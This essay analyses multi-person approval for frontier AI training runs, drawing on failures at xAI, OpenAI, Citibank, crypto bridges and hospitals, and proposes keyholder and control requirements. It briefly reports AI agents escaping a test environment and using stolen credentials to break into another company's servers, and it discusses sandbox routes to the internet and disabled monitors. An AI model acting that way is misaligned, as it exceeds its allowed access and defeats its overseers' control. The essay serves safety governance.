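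On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. The same day, xAI deleted a line from Grok's public prompt that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. But in an apology on July 12, xAI traced the behaviour to another part of the system, where an update late on July 7 had brought outdated code back into use. This code gave Grok further instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering. A reviewer who looked only at the main prompt would not necessarily have seen these instructions.

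The other two promises are harder to judge. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the July update, so either the company broke its promise within two months or a reviewer approved the change without realizing what it would do, as Citibank's staff did. The update was active for about 16 hours before xAI switched off the bot's replies. That is slow for a team meant to be on duty around the clock, although the posts that caused most of the outcry came towards the end of that period.

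### A missing request and a missing block

At xAI, nobody seems to have disputed that a prompt change needed a review, but someone made the change without one and the system deployed it. Software can reject any prompt that lacks a second person's approval, which would solve most of this problem.

Software would have helped less with GPT-4 Turbo. A program can check that a model has an approval, but someone first has to specify which models need one. If the chief executive can mark a model as exempt, the program will let it through and record nothing unusual. A safer rule would have required approval for the exemption itself, with the lawyer's written opinion attached, so that Murati did not have to check anything by word of mouth.

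The Indian test differed from the other cases because Microsoft, which skipped the review, also controlled the servers. If the partnership allowed it, OpenAI could have withheld the model until the joint board approved its use. Once Microsoft had a working copy, OpenAI depended on Microsoft's good faith and on somebody noticing if a review was skipped.

### What this means for training runs

None of these incidents concerned the start of a training run. The Deployment Safety Board reviewed models that OpenAI had already built, and a new system prompt doesn't change the underlying model. Applying these incidents to training means assuming that companies treat training approvals much as they treated release approvals.

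That assumption is partly reasonable, because the same executives decide on both and face the same competition. A definition can also cause the same trouble, because a team in a hurry will have reasons to argue that its run is not a frontier run under OpenAI's 2026 guidelines.

A frontier training run is much harder to start unnoticed than a prompt change. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks and needs a large budget and many staff, so one employee could hardly launch it alone. The Grok prompt change more closely resembles the small changes people make during a run. An engineer might give the model access to another tool, loosen a network filter or turn off a monitor that keeps raising false alarms. Each can be a one-line edit that takes effect immediately, and an approval given at the start of the run would not cover it.

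The India case is a closer parallel to a training run that involves a partner. A partner with a copy of the model and its own chips can continue training the model as well as deploy it. If only the developer's internal rules require approval, the partner is not obliged to get it.

Mistakes in dangerous training are also harder to undo. xAI could restore the old prompt in minutes, and Microsoft could have ended its test at any time. Stopping a training run does not reverse what the model has already done with its tools, and someone could still steal the partly trained model.

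Like the wallet thefts, these cases cannot show how often the safeguard fails, and Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the joint board had reviewed several frontier models. Outsiders know about the failures because Grok behaved bizarrely in public and former insiders spoke to reporters, some of them also testifying under oath in a lawsuit. If a company skipped the review of a training run, there would be no users to notice anything odd.

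## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A rule that needs three approvals can still fail because of a single problem. At Citibank, three people failed to catch one misunderstanding, and at Bybit the thieves only had to break into one supplier. The table compares what each rule required on paper with what had to go wrong for it to fail.

| Case | Nominal quorum | What really had to fail | Motive | How it came to light | Repair, made or possible |
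|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman lock before 1977 | Two officers in each of (normally) two centres, plus a lock | The officers alone, because the code was in the centre | Readiness for war | A former launch officer's account | SAC sent the code with the launch order |
| Punjab National Bank | Two or three employees per message | Allegedly one employee with two passwords | Alleged fraud | A manager insisted on a cash deposit | Possible: link SWIFT to the ledger |
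| Citibank | 3 of 3 | One shared misunderstanding of a form | None (honest mistake) | A routine comparison next morning | Regulators ordered better controls |
| Ronin | 5 of 9 | One company's systems | Easing heavy traffic, then theft | A user could not withdraw money | 8 of 9, new validators |
| Bybit | Three signers | One software supplier | Theft | The ether was gone | The supplier rebuilt its systems |
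| Drift | 2 of 5 | Two deceived signers | Theft | The money was gone | Possible: higher quorum and a delay |
| Sydney children's hospital | Two nurses | One wrong answer, shared with the second nurse | Probably saving time | Researchers watched | Possible: separate calculations |
| Norwegian patient records | One employee, with later review | One employee who typed any reason | Getting work done | Researchers and auditors | Wider normal access at one trust |
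| Internet root key, 2020 | 3 of 7 officers | Nothing failed, but no officer attended | Keeping DNS working | ICANN announced it in advance | A written emergency procedure |
| Cryptographers' election | 3 of 3 | One lost key, which blocked the count | Preventing collusion | The association announced it | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4 in India | A joint board of two companies | Microsoft alone | Testing a product early | Insiders' accounts | Possible: OpenAI withholds the model |
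| GPT-4 Turbo | The same joint board | One alleged misstatement of a lawyer's opinion | Unknown | A colleague asked the lawyer | The board reviewed the model |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Code review | One person with access | Not disclosed | Users saw strange answers | xAI promised stricter checks |

The evidence for these rows varies in strength. A judge established the facts about Citibank at trial, while the entries for Punjab National Bank and GPT-4 Turbo depend on allegations and disputed testimony. The Minuteman entry relies on SAC's own history, quoted in Blair (2015), not on the disputed story of the eight zeros.

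Of the three cryptocurrency thefts, only the one at Drift required the attacker to get past as many people as the quorum specified. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes measuring this gap by finding the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If a rule requires approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the five read the same out-of-date data feed, that number is one, because the feed alone can mislead a quorum. Adding five more reviewers leaves the number at one if three signatures are still enough, but raising the threshold to four increases it to two, because the action then needs another fault in addition to the bad feed.

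The number of separate faults needed for approval to fail also depends on how far back one traces their causes. Two reviewers who use different software tools seem to fail only if two separate faults occur, but one fault is enough if both tools query the same database. Finding another shared source can lower the count but never raise it. Ronin's count, for example, drops from two to one once the leftover permission is included. The guarantees in He and Yu hold only if someone has listed all the shared sources. That is difficult because some sources, such as the false belief at Citibank about three fields on a form, are ones nobody would have thought to list.

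### Five kinds of failure

Most of the cases fit one of five descriptions:

- The key is not a real obstacle. Minuteman crews already had the unlock code, and someone at xAI could change Grok's prompt without the required review.
- Approvers share an error. Citibank's reviewers misunderstood the same form, Bybit's signers trusted the same web page, and nurses in Sydney told each other their answers.
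- Approvers collude or share credentials. Employees of Punjab National Bank allegedly did both, and Sky Mavis could sign for Axie DAO.
- Someone declares the rule inapplicable. Altman allegedly told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review.
- The exception becomes routine. Norwegian hospital staff authorised themselves so often that it became a normal way to open patient records.

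Adding a keyholder helps with some of these problems and not others. It makes collusion harder, since the conspirators have to recruit one more person. It helps against a shared error only if the new keyholder sees different evidence. It doesn't help if the lock is open or someone has decided that the rule does not apply, because nobody then needs the new keyholder's approval. And if staff already use an exception every day, another required signature gives them one more reason to keep using it.

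Several cases fit two descriptions. At Ronin, one company could produce another's signature, but only because a temporary exception had stayed in place after it was no longer needed. The hospital checks in Sydney failed because colleagues shared errors, which spread because telling a colleague the answer had become normal practice. The Minuteman force had an open lock, and according to Blair, its crews routinely slept in breach of the two-person rule. In such cases, fixing one problem may leave the other. For example, Sky Mavis could have removed Axie DAO's old permission and still granted another in the next busy month.

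Other cases do not fit the five descriptions well. In India, Microsoft went ahead without asking and apparently did not argue that the review was unnecessary. Since it controlled the servers, the case is closest to an open lock. At Drift, the attacker deceived exactly as many signers as the rule required, so the simplest explanation is that two signatures were too few for what they protected. In the cryptographers' election, the rule blocked something legitimate. The same nearly happened with the root key ceremony, but ICANN made an exception. The five descriptions leave out such lockouts because they cover only actions that should not have gone ahead.

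### What a shared cause does to the odds

Engineers who install backup equipment face the same problem, since some failures disable every unit at once. They often estimate its size with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable every component together. Beta is the fraction of failures in the second group.

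The same arithmetic applies to keyholders. Suppose, for illustration, that each keyholder wrongly approves a dangerous run with probability p = 0.05.

1. If two keyholders err independently, both wrongly approve with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 25 times in 10,000 dangerous runs.
2. Now suppose a share b = 0.2 of each keyholder's errors comes from a cause that misleads everyone. That cause alone lets a run through with probability bp = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.
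3. Each keyholder's remaining errors have probability (1 − b)p = 0.04, and both keyholders make one with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
4. The total is about bp + ((1 − b)p)² = 0.0116, or 116 times in 10,000.
5. A third keyholder changes only the last part, which becomes 0.04³ = 0.000064. The total falls to about 0.0101.

If the keyholders were independent, adding a third would make wrongful approval 20 times rarer. With the common cause, a third keyholder reduces it by only 13%, and no number of additional keyholders can bring it below 0.01, or 100 runs in 10,000. Halving b from 0.2 to 0.1 helps more, because two keyholders then wrongly approve only about 70 runs in 10,000.

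*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. It shows that one auditor whose weaknesses differ from those of the system it is checking can catch more than any number of auditors that share them.

No one knows how large b should be for a group of executives. Engineers typically assume 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) labels 20% "poorly separated". Rausand and Lundteigen list conditions that make shared failures more likely, including having the same procedures, software, staff and interface. Citibank's three reviewers shared at least the procedure and the software.

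Nuclear engineers use a similar adjustment for human error, taken from a 1983 handbook, which raises the chance of a second error after a first one. Its intermediate settings for the degree of dependence are 5%, 14% and 50%. With p = 0.05, the chance that two people both err would be about 0.005 at the lowest of these settings and 0.026 at the highest. But *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no technical basis for these settings, and that engineers have used them unchanged for four decades.

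Yang and Park tried to measure dependence by having students operate a simulated nuclear plant. In their eight example pairs of actions, dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. For each pair, the same student performed both actions, and only one or two of the 12 to 16 students failed at both. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about two executives who review the same safety case, except that dependence can be much higher than 20%.

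For AI reviewers, b may be higher than 0.2. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. From this they calculate a b of roughly 0.46, but they call the figure indicative because the judges were scoring text, not auditing. With that value and p = 0.05, two keyholders would wrongly approve about 237 dangerous runs in 10,000, more than nine times as many as two independent keyholders would.

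People who share nothing obvious can also fail together. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being harder than others. Likewise, a company's own reviewer and a government inspector who have never met could both miss a subtle flaw in a sandbox.

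The beta-factor model probably understates the value of a third keyholder. It assumes that a common cause defeats everyone, but a misleading test result might fool two keyholders and not the third. Against an attacker, the model is too optimistic. It treats a shared failure as a chance event that happens in a fifth of attempts, whereas the people who robbed Bybit looked for something that would mislead all three signers and found it in the web page the signers shared.

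### What a lockout costs

Keyholders can also fail to answer. Suppose, again for illustration, that each is reachable with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The last two columns of the table use the same error rates as before.

| Rule | Enough keyholders reachable | Wrongful approval if independent | Wrongful approval if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 90% | 0.0025 | 0.0116 |
| 3 of 3 | 86% | 0.000125 | 0.0101 |
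| 2 of 3 | 99% | 0.00725 | 0.0147 |

If the keyholders are independent, relaxing the rule from three of three to two of three looks reckless, because it makes wrongful approval 58 times as likely in return for avoiding a delay on about one occasion in seven. With the common cause, wrongful approval becomes only about one and a half times as likely because, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain, the common part of the risk in the beta-factor model is the same under every voting rule.

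This weakens the case for unanimity. A company whose keyholders all read the same report gets little safety from requiring every signature, but still suffers every delay. Unanimity is worth much more if the keyholders work from separate evidence.

Absences can have a common cause too. If a fifth of each keyholder's absences come from something that keeps everyone away, the two-of-three rule fails 1.5% of the time instead of 0.7%. The pandemic was such a cause for ICANN's officers.

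### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

In the arithmetic so far, adding a keyholder who must also sign never makes wrongful approval more likely. But in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra safeguards can do more harm than good. The United States had rushed to put more guards at its nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

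The first is common error. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A spare engine can keep a plane in the air, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine has, say, a 1% chance of failing on a flight, a plane with one engine crashes 1% of the time, a plane with two 0.8% and a plane with three 1.2%, so the third engine makes the plane more dangerous. Sagan wrote that Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

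An extra guard can do comparable damage by helping the thieves. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Guards may make up much of the staff with access, so that figure does not measure the risk from any one guard.

Keyholders differ somewhat from engines because, if everyone must sign, a corrupt newcomer cannot start a training run alone. The risk rises when a company adds keyholders without raising the number of signatures required. If each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a run, moving from two of three signatures to two of five roughly triples the chance of wrongful approval, from 0.7% to 2.3%, because ten different pairs can approve a run instead of three.

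Sagan's next reason is shirking. People, unlike machines, know when they have a backup, and they make less effort because they expect others to catch the problem. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the mistake, though one crash cannot show that.

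Shirking has to be severe before two keyholders become worse than one. Suppose a lone keyholder wrongly approves 5% of dangerous runs. Two independent keyholders do worse only if each wrongly approves more than about 22%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 0.05. The Sydney hospital's results are consistent with shirking but do not prove it, because the nurses' habit of sharing answers could explain them just as well.

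Finally, Sagan described overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. His main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a launch in unusually cold weather. Each critical joint in the booster rockets had two rubber seals. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters first supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second seal would hold if the first failed, but the cold had stiffened both seals.

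The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on time, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat abnormal risks as acceptable. Sagan thought neither explained why the managers gave way that night. But the explanations are compatible, since people under pressure have good reason to welcome the thought of a backup. Similarly, a team could propose a riskier training run because three leaders will review it, and the leaders could approve it because Control Room can halt the model in 35 seconds.

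Norman adds that dedicated employees defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. The Norwegian hospital staff who borrowed one another's logins fit this description. Norman also warns against relying on training to prevent this, because even the best and most motivated people bypass safeguards.

### How strong the effect is

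In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another's performance and added reasons why a larger force might perform worse. Hurried recruitment can weaken background checks, and longer shifts make guards tired. But he objected that Sagan's results depended on numbers Sagan had assumed.

In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force is then much more effective than in Sagan's version and never collapses. With a reduction of 5%, it soon approaches complete effectiveness. Nobody had public data to show which version was right.

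Bunn also pointed out that extra people allow new kinds of protection. A very small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but might make little difference in a force of twenty. Approvals also depend on having enough people, because a company with only one qualified reviewer cannot have one person write a safety case and another challenge it.

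*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argued that an earlier article in the journal that published Sagan's had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. It distinguished failures that spread between components from failures with an outside cause. An engine fire is an example of the first sort, and a false figure that reaches every keyholder is an example of the second. Adding a keyholder does not make a false figure more likely, but it may add a risk of failures that spread, for instance if the new keyholder persuades the others to trust a bad argument.

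In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation. Officials in the model hired more guards whenever security seemed too low, but their capacity to supervise the guards stayed the same. Infiltrators could join more easily as the force grew. Security improved at first, then fell before it reached the target, and the officials responded by hiring still more guards. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a reversal by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. The reversal depends on the assumption that supervision does not keep up with hiring, so the simulation shows how redundancy could backfire but does not measure how often it does.

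*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model, reaches a similarly conditional result. In the model, people always make less effort when others join the team, but whether the whole team becomes less reliable depends on how much trouble each person saves by relaxing a little.

The replies do not refute Sagan's warning, but they give no reason to prefer a single keyholder. They imply that the right number of keyholders has to be determined by measurement, and almost no measurements exist for approvals of this kind.

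### Cases chosen because they failed

Most of the cases are known because something went wrong. Courts, regulators and reporters investigate a billion-dollar loss, but when a second approver stops a payment, nobody publishes an inquiry and there may be little record of the refusal. The thirteen cases in the table therefore can't show how often multi-key approval fails, or even whether it usually works.

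These cases also can't establish that a feature common among the failures caused them. If all the approvers relied on the same screen in nine out of ten failed systems, but also in nine out of ten successful ones, that arrangement would not distinguish the failures. The detailed record of a single case can partly make up for this. The trial evidence about Citibank traces how the form misled each reviewer, so a shared screen can clearly mislead three people, though nobody knows how often it does.

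Some failures are also missing from the record because they did no visible harm. The Minuteman lock is an example, since no crew launched a missile without authority. After leaving the service in 1974, Blair wrote to the Air Force about the danger of terrorists seizing a launch centre, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article that urged it to activate the locks. McNamara still believed in 2004 that they had worked all along. Missing failures make multi-key approval look better than it is, which counteracts the effect of missing successes, but we can't tell from these cases which effect is larger.

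The Sydney study is the main exception, because researchers watched nurses give ordinary doses whether or not anything went wrong. An inquiry into a single accident would not have shown how rarely nurses check independently. But the study covers only one hospital, and giving medicine is very different from approving a training run. The root key ceremonies are also public whether they go well or badly, but an organisation that publishes every ceremony is not typical.

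Routine incident reports can fill some of the gap. Blair (2015) describes a list, released through a freedom of information request, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The incidents ranged from equipment faults to deliberate violations of safety rules. Such a list includes small failures that never became disasters, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times crews handled the weapons without incident.

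Because data were scarce, Bunn proposed using the results of mock attacks to find out how the size of a guard force affected its performance. American nuclear sites already held such exercises, but he wanted independent teams to design them, since guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might be shirking. The guards also knew when an exercise was under way, which probably made them more alert than usual.

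## Requirements for keyholders and for the approval system

There are too few measurements for an AI company to calculate the best set of keyholders for a frontier training run, but it can avoid the arrangements that failed at Punjab National Bank, Citibank, Ronin and elsewhere. Those failures show that certain weaknesses are real, but not how much any remedy would help, and every remedy has drawbacks.

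### Keyholders who can fail separately

Altman was Murati's boss when he allegedly told her that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review. Murati checked anyway, but a company should not count on employees to double-check what their boss tells them. Keyholders should have different bosses, and at least one should answer to the board instead of the chief executive. This makes deadlock more likely, because no single manager can settle a disagreement between keyholders.

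Pay can also discourage scrutiny. Punjab National Bank's regional office saw the Brady House branch as a star performer, which may have made the office less inclined to ask where the growth came from. A keyholder whose bonus depends on a launch has a similar reason not to look hard for problems. Fixed pay would remove the bonus, but senior people at AI companies often own shares as well, and few may be willing to give them up. A company might have to settle for barring keyholders from selling their shares for several years, so that a later disaster would cost them money.

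Each keyholder also needs their own login, device and administrator. Shetty allegedly had two passwords, and Sky Mavis could sign for Axie DAO. Separate administrators are expensive, though devices are cheap. More keys also mean more chances to lose one, and a sealed spare for each keyholder would have saved the cryptographers' election.

Citibank's reviewers had separate logins but made the same mistake because they all relied on one form. For a training run, one keyholder might read the safety case, another order tests from inside the sandbox, and a third examine the monitoring records. This takes staff time and computing power. The keyholders may also disagree simply because they saw different things, so they should compare findings after each has written down a view.

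At least one keyholder should come from outside the company. After 1977, Minuteman crews needed a code from someone outside the launch centres, so two crews who conspired could no longer launch by themselves. An outside keyholder offers similar protection when all of a company's managers want a training run to go ahead. It also slows decisions and increases the risk of leaks.

The outsider must also have no hope of favours from the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying one of them, Goodfire, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assessor that hoped for such an offer would have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

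Finally, keyholders need fixed terms, so that none stays as long as Shetty, who spent seven years at one branch. They also need trained deputies for times when they can't attend, as in 2020, when the pandemic kept ICANN's officers at home. Both measures add risk, because rotation means some keyholders will always be new to the job, and each deputy is another person an attacker could deceive or bribe. A deputy's key should therefore work only during a recorded absence. That absence should have an end date, because Ronin's bridge lost its money through a temporary permission without one.

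### Testing whether keyholders are independent

For each pair of keyholders, a company can ask who could dismiss both, which administrator could reset both accounts, and which document or web page both rely on. A single fault at any of these points could produce two approvals. This check is a practical version of the count that He and Yu propose, and both miss any shared cause that nobody thinks to list.

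Practice cases with planted flaws can reveal some of this hidden dependence. Suppose two keyholders each review the same 40 cases, and each misses the flaw in eight. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the flaw in about one or two cases. If both miss it in six, their mistakes overlap heavily, and the second signature adds much less protection than the company assumed. That is true even if the overlap arises because some flaws are harder to spot, since hard flaws in real runs would get past both keyholders too.

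At half a day per case, 40 cases would take each keyholder four working weeks, so a company would probably spread them over a year or more. Keyholders who know they are in an exercise will be more careful than usual, as Bunn noted about guards. The test is better for finding mistakes that two people share than for measuring how often they make them.

### Why keyholders need protection from dismissal

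On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the research group OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

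OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. The company also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

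In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation was under way. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

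The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI gave no specifics, and the three were defending their own conduct. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch et al. (2026) point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed an accord committing it to work with an outside auditor. The timing looks bad but does not establish a motive.

The case for protecting keyholders holds whichever account is true. If the three did break clear rules, OpenAI had grounds to dismiss them, but colleagues who do not know the details cannot tell whether they were dismissed for that or for being inconvenient. The letter says that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A keyholder who is also unsure might approve a training run they would otherwise refuse.

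Dismissing a keyholder can also change the decision. Suppose a run needs all three keyholders to sign and one refuses. If the chief executive can dismiss that person and appoint someone more willing to sign, the chief executive effectively holds that key and could take over the other two in the same way. There is no indication that any of the three dismissed employees could veto a run, so this did not happen at OpenAI.

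To stop a chief executive from replacing a keyholder who refuses approval, a company could let only a board committee remove keyholders and require it to give written reasons. Someone other than the chief executive would choose the successor, and the original refusal would stand until the successor had done a new review of the evidence. These rules would also make it harder to remove a keyholder who is leaking secrets. The company could reduce that problem by cutting off the suspect's access immediately and passing the key to a deputy whom the chief executive did not choose.

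Staff who answer an outside keyholder's questions also need protection, because an outsider learns little from people who are afraid to talk. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help the company too, because it could cite the specific rule an employee had broken.

Wang's part of the dispute involves another common weakness, leftover access. She said that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. If a company accepted approvals by email, such access might let one person read another's approvals, or even send approvals in their name.

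### How OpenAI's review panel compares

The table compares the requirements above with OpenAI's review panel, on which a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist each hold a veto.

| Requirement | OpenAI's panel, as 卜 describes it |
|---|---|
| Different bosses | Doubtful, since safety staff report into research |
| Pay not tied to the launch | Nothing on reviewers' pay |
| Separate logins and devices | Vetoes, with no technical keys |
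| Separate evidence | Partly, through the dissent report |
| An outside keyholder | None, though auditors can check the safety case |
| Protection from dismissal | None mentioned |
| Rotation and deputies | None mentioned |

The doubt about reporting lines comes from a reorganisation earlier in 2026. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. If the head of safety is anywhere in that reporting chain, Chen or people under him may hold two of the three vetoes.

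There is a good argument for the merger. According to The Next Web, Chen reasoned that safety staff inside research have a say in decisions about a model from the start, instead of only checking it before launch. Critics thought the merger would make safety staff less independent. Both can be true, because influencing a model's design is a different job from refusing a training run. OpenAI could keep its safety researchers inside research and give the safety veto to someone who answers to the board.

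The panel may also violate separation of duties. The senior leader who answers for a run's safety case may be a head of research or a research vice-president, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training"), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. One seat on the panel belongs to a person with the same title. Unless OpenAI excludes the run's own leader from the panel, that leader can hold one of the three vetoes, leaving only two independent ones.

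The dissent report gives panel members better evidence than Citibank's reviewers had, and the panel's vetoes make it strict. But the panel has no outsider and its members have no job protection, so it depends heavily on three executives being willing to disappoint their own colleagues.

### What the keyholders approve

Good keyholders are of little use if their signatures can authorise something different from what they reviewed, as happened at Bybit. An approval should therefore include an exact description of the run, and the software that starts jobs should compare that description with what it is about to launch.

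The table shows such a description for a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the threshold for the EU's extra duties. The run would take about 58 days on 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The fingerprints are hashes, like those that signers can compare before approving a cryptocurrency transaction.

| Item | Entry for the invented run | Failure it guards against |
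|---|---|---|
| Code version | Fingerprint of the training code | Signers approve one thing and run another (Bybit) |
| Data | Fingerprints of the tasks and graders | The same |
| Starting model | Fingerprint of the saved model | The same |
| Computing budget | 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, with the rest at renewal | A small approval covers a large run |
| Safeguards | Tests find no route to any outside address, and monitoring receives data | A label is mistaken for the result (Citibank) |
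| Stop conditions | Pause if the model reaches the internet, or if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | An acknowledged alert stops nothing (OpenAI, September 2026) |
| Expiry | Start within 14 days, and stop 30 days after starting | Old signatures and permissions still work (Drift, Ronin) |

Such precision creates paperwork, because engineers constantly fix bugs and adjust settings. They will want to treat most changes as too small to need approval. If the team decides what counts as small, it can approve its own changes, much as anyone who could exempt GPT-4 Turbo from review could in effect release it. A safer rule would require new signatures for any change to an item in the description, unless the change is on a short list that the keyholders agreed to beforehand. That list could include replacing a broken chip, restarting from the run's own latest saved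 copy or tightening a safeguard.

Teams could also avoid review by splitting a run into smaller jobs. If approval were required from 10²⁶ operations, ten jobs of 5 × 10²⁵ would each fall below the threshold. The system should add up all the computing used for a model, for earlier versions of it and for other models that produce its data or grade its answers. OpenAI's guidelines already ask for something similar. According to IT之家, they say a company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including generating data and grading. However, many harmless experiments will eventually add up to a large total, so each project would need a modest amount of computing it can use without approval.

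If a keyholder does not answer, the system should record a refusal. Punjab National Bank's regional office received only two of twelve monthly reports from its Brady House branch and still certified the branch as compliant. Under this rule, holidays and illness can delay a sound training run, which is one more reason to have deputies.

The job software must also block the run when the approval system is down. In the hypothetical run, it would check the signatures at the start, then check every 15 minutes for a new message confirming that no keyholder had withdrawn consent. If no message arrived, it would save the model and pause. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, each hour of pause would cost $200,000, so the company would want a backup server to send these messages.

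OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safeguards for AI in development: training offline, halts within 35 seconds") reports that the company trains models in environments without internet access and automatically stops work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This covers one of the stop conditions in the table, but it doesn't block a run that lacks signatures.

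No AI agent should hold a key or be able to reach one. Chan reports that in 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into another company's servers. Agents also have to be kept away from the accounts that can reset a key, the web page where keyholders read requests, and the code that checks signatures. People would have to maintain all of these without help from coding agents, which would be slow and unpopular. An agent could still help a keyholder search the evidence, but if all five keyholders used the same model, they could all miss the same things.

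### The run from request to renewal

The invented company has five keyholders: a head of research who is not leading this run, the head of safety, the head of security, a member of the board's safety committee and an outside assessor. Any three can approve a run if one of them is the outside assessor.

Suppose a training run needs signatures from three of five keyholders, four from the company and one from outside. Each keyholder wrongly approves 5% of dangerous runs, and a fifth of the company keyholders' errors come from something that misleads all four. The outsider has separate evidence and errs independently. If any three signatures are enough, about 107 in 10,000 dangerous runs get through, mostly because the four were misled together. If one of the three signatures must be the outsider's, about 10 do. Most of that benefit disappears if the outsider only reads the same safety case as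 everyone else.

The condition also allows one person's absence to block approval. If the outsider is unreachable one day in twenty, no approval can be given on those days. A deputy who is unreachable equally often, but independently, would reduce that to one day in 400.

Two weeks before the planned start, the training team submits the description and its safety case. Each keyholder writes down an estimate of the risk before seeing anyone else's. The outsider orders a test that tries to connect to outside addresses from inside the sandbox, and every attempt fails. The head of safety, the head of security and the outsider sign. The board member refuses because the evidence on monitoring seems insufficient, and the head of research is travelling and does not reply. The run has the three signatures it needs and can start, but the team must answer the board member's objection in writing.

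Under OpenAI's rule, that refusal would have stopped the run. A company that fears a wrongful approval far more than a delay might reasonably prefer individual vetoes. The three-of-five rule keeps one very cautious person from blocking every run, but it also lets a majority overrule the only person who has noticed a problem.

On day 9 a group of chips fails, and the engineers restart from the latest saved copy. The software accepts the existing signatures because a restart is on the agreed list, so the engineers don't need to contact a keyholder.

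On day 12 the team wants to let the model download software packages from an internal server. This changes a safeguard, so the job software rejects the new settings, and training continues with the old ones. The outsider has the sandbox test repeated with the server connected, and this time the test reveals a route through the server to the internet. The team closes the gap, the test passes, and three keyholders approve the change on day 16. The team has gone four days without a useful tool, but the chips have kept working.

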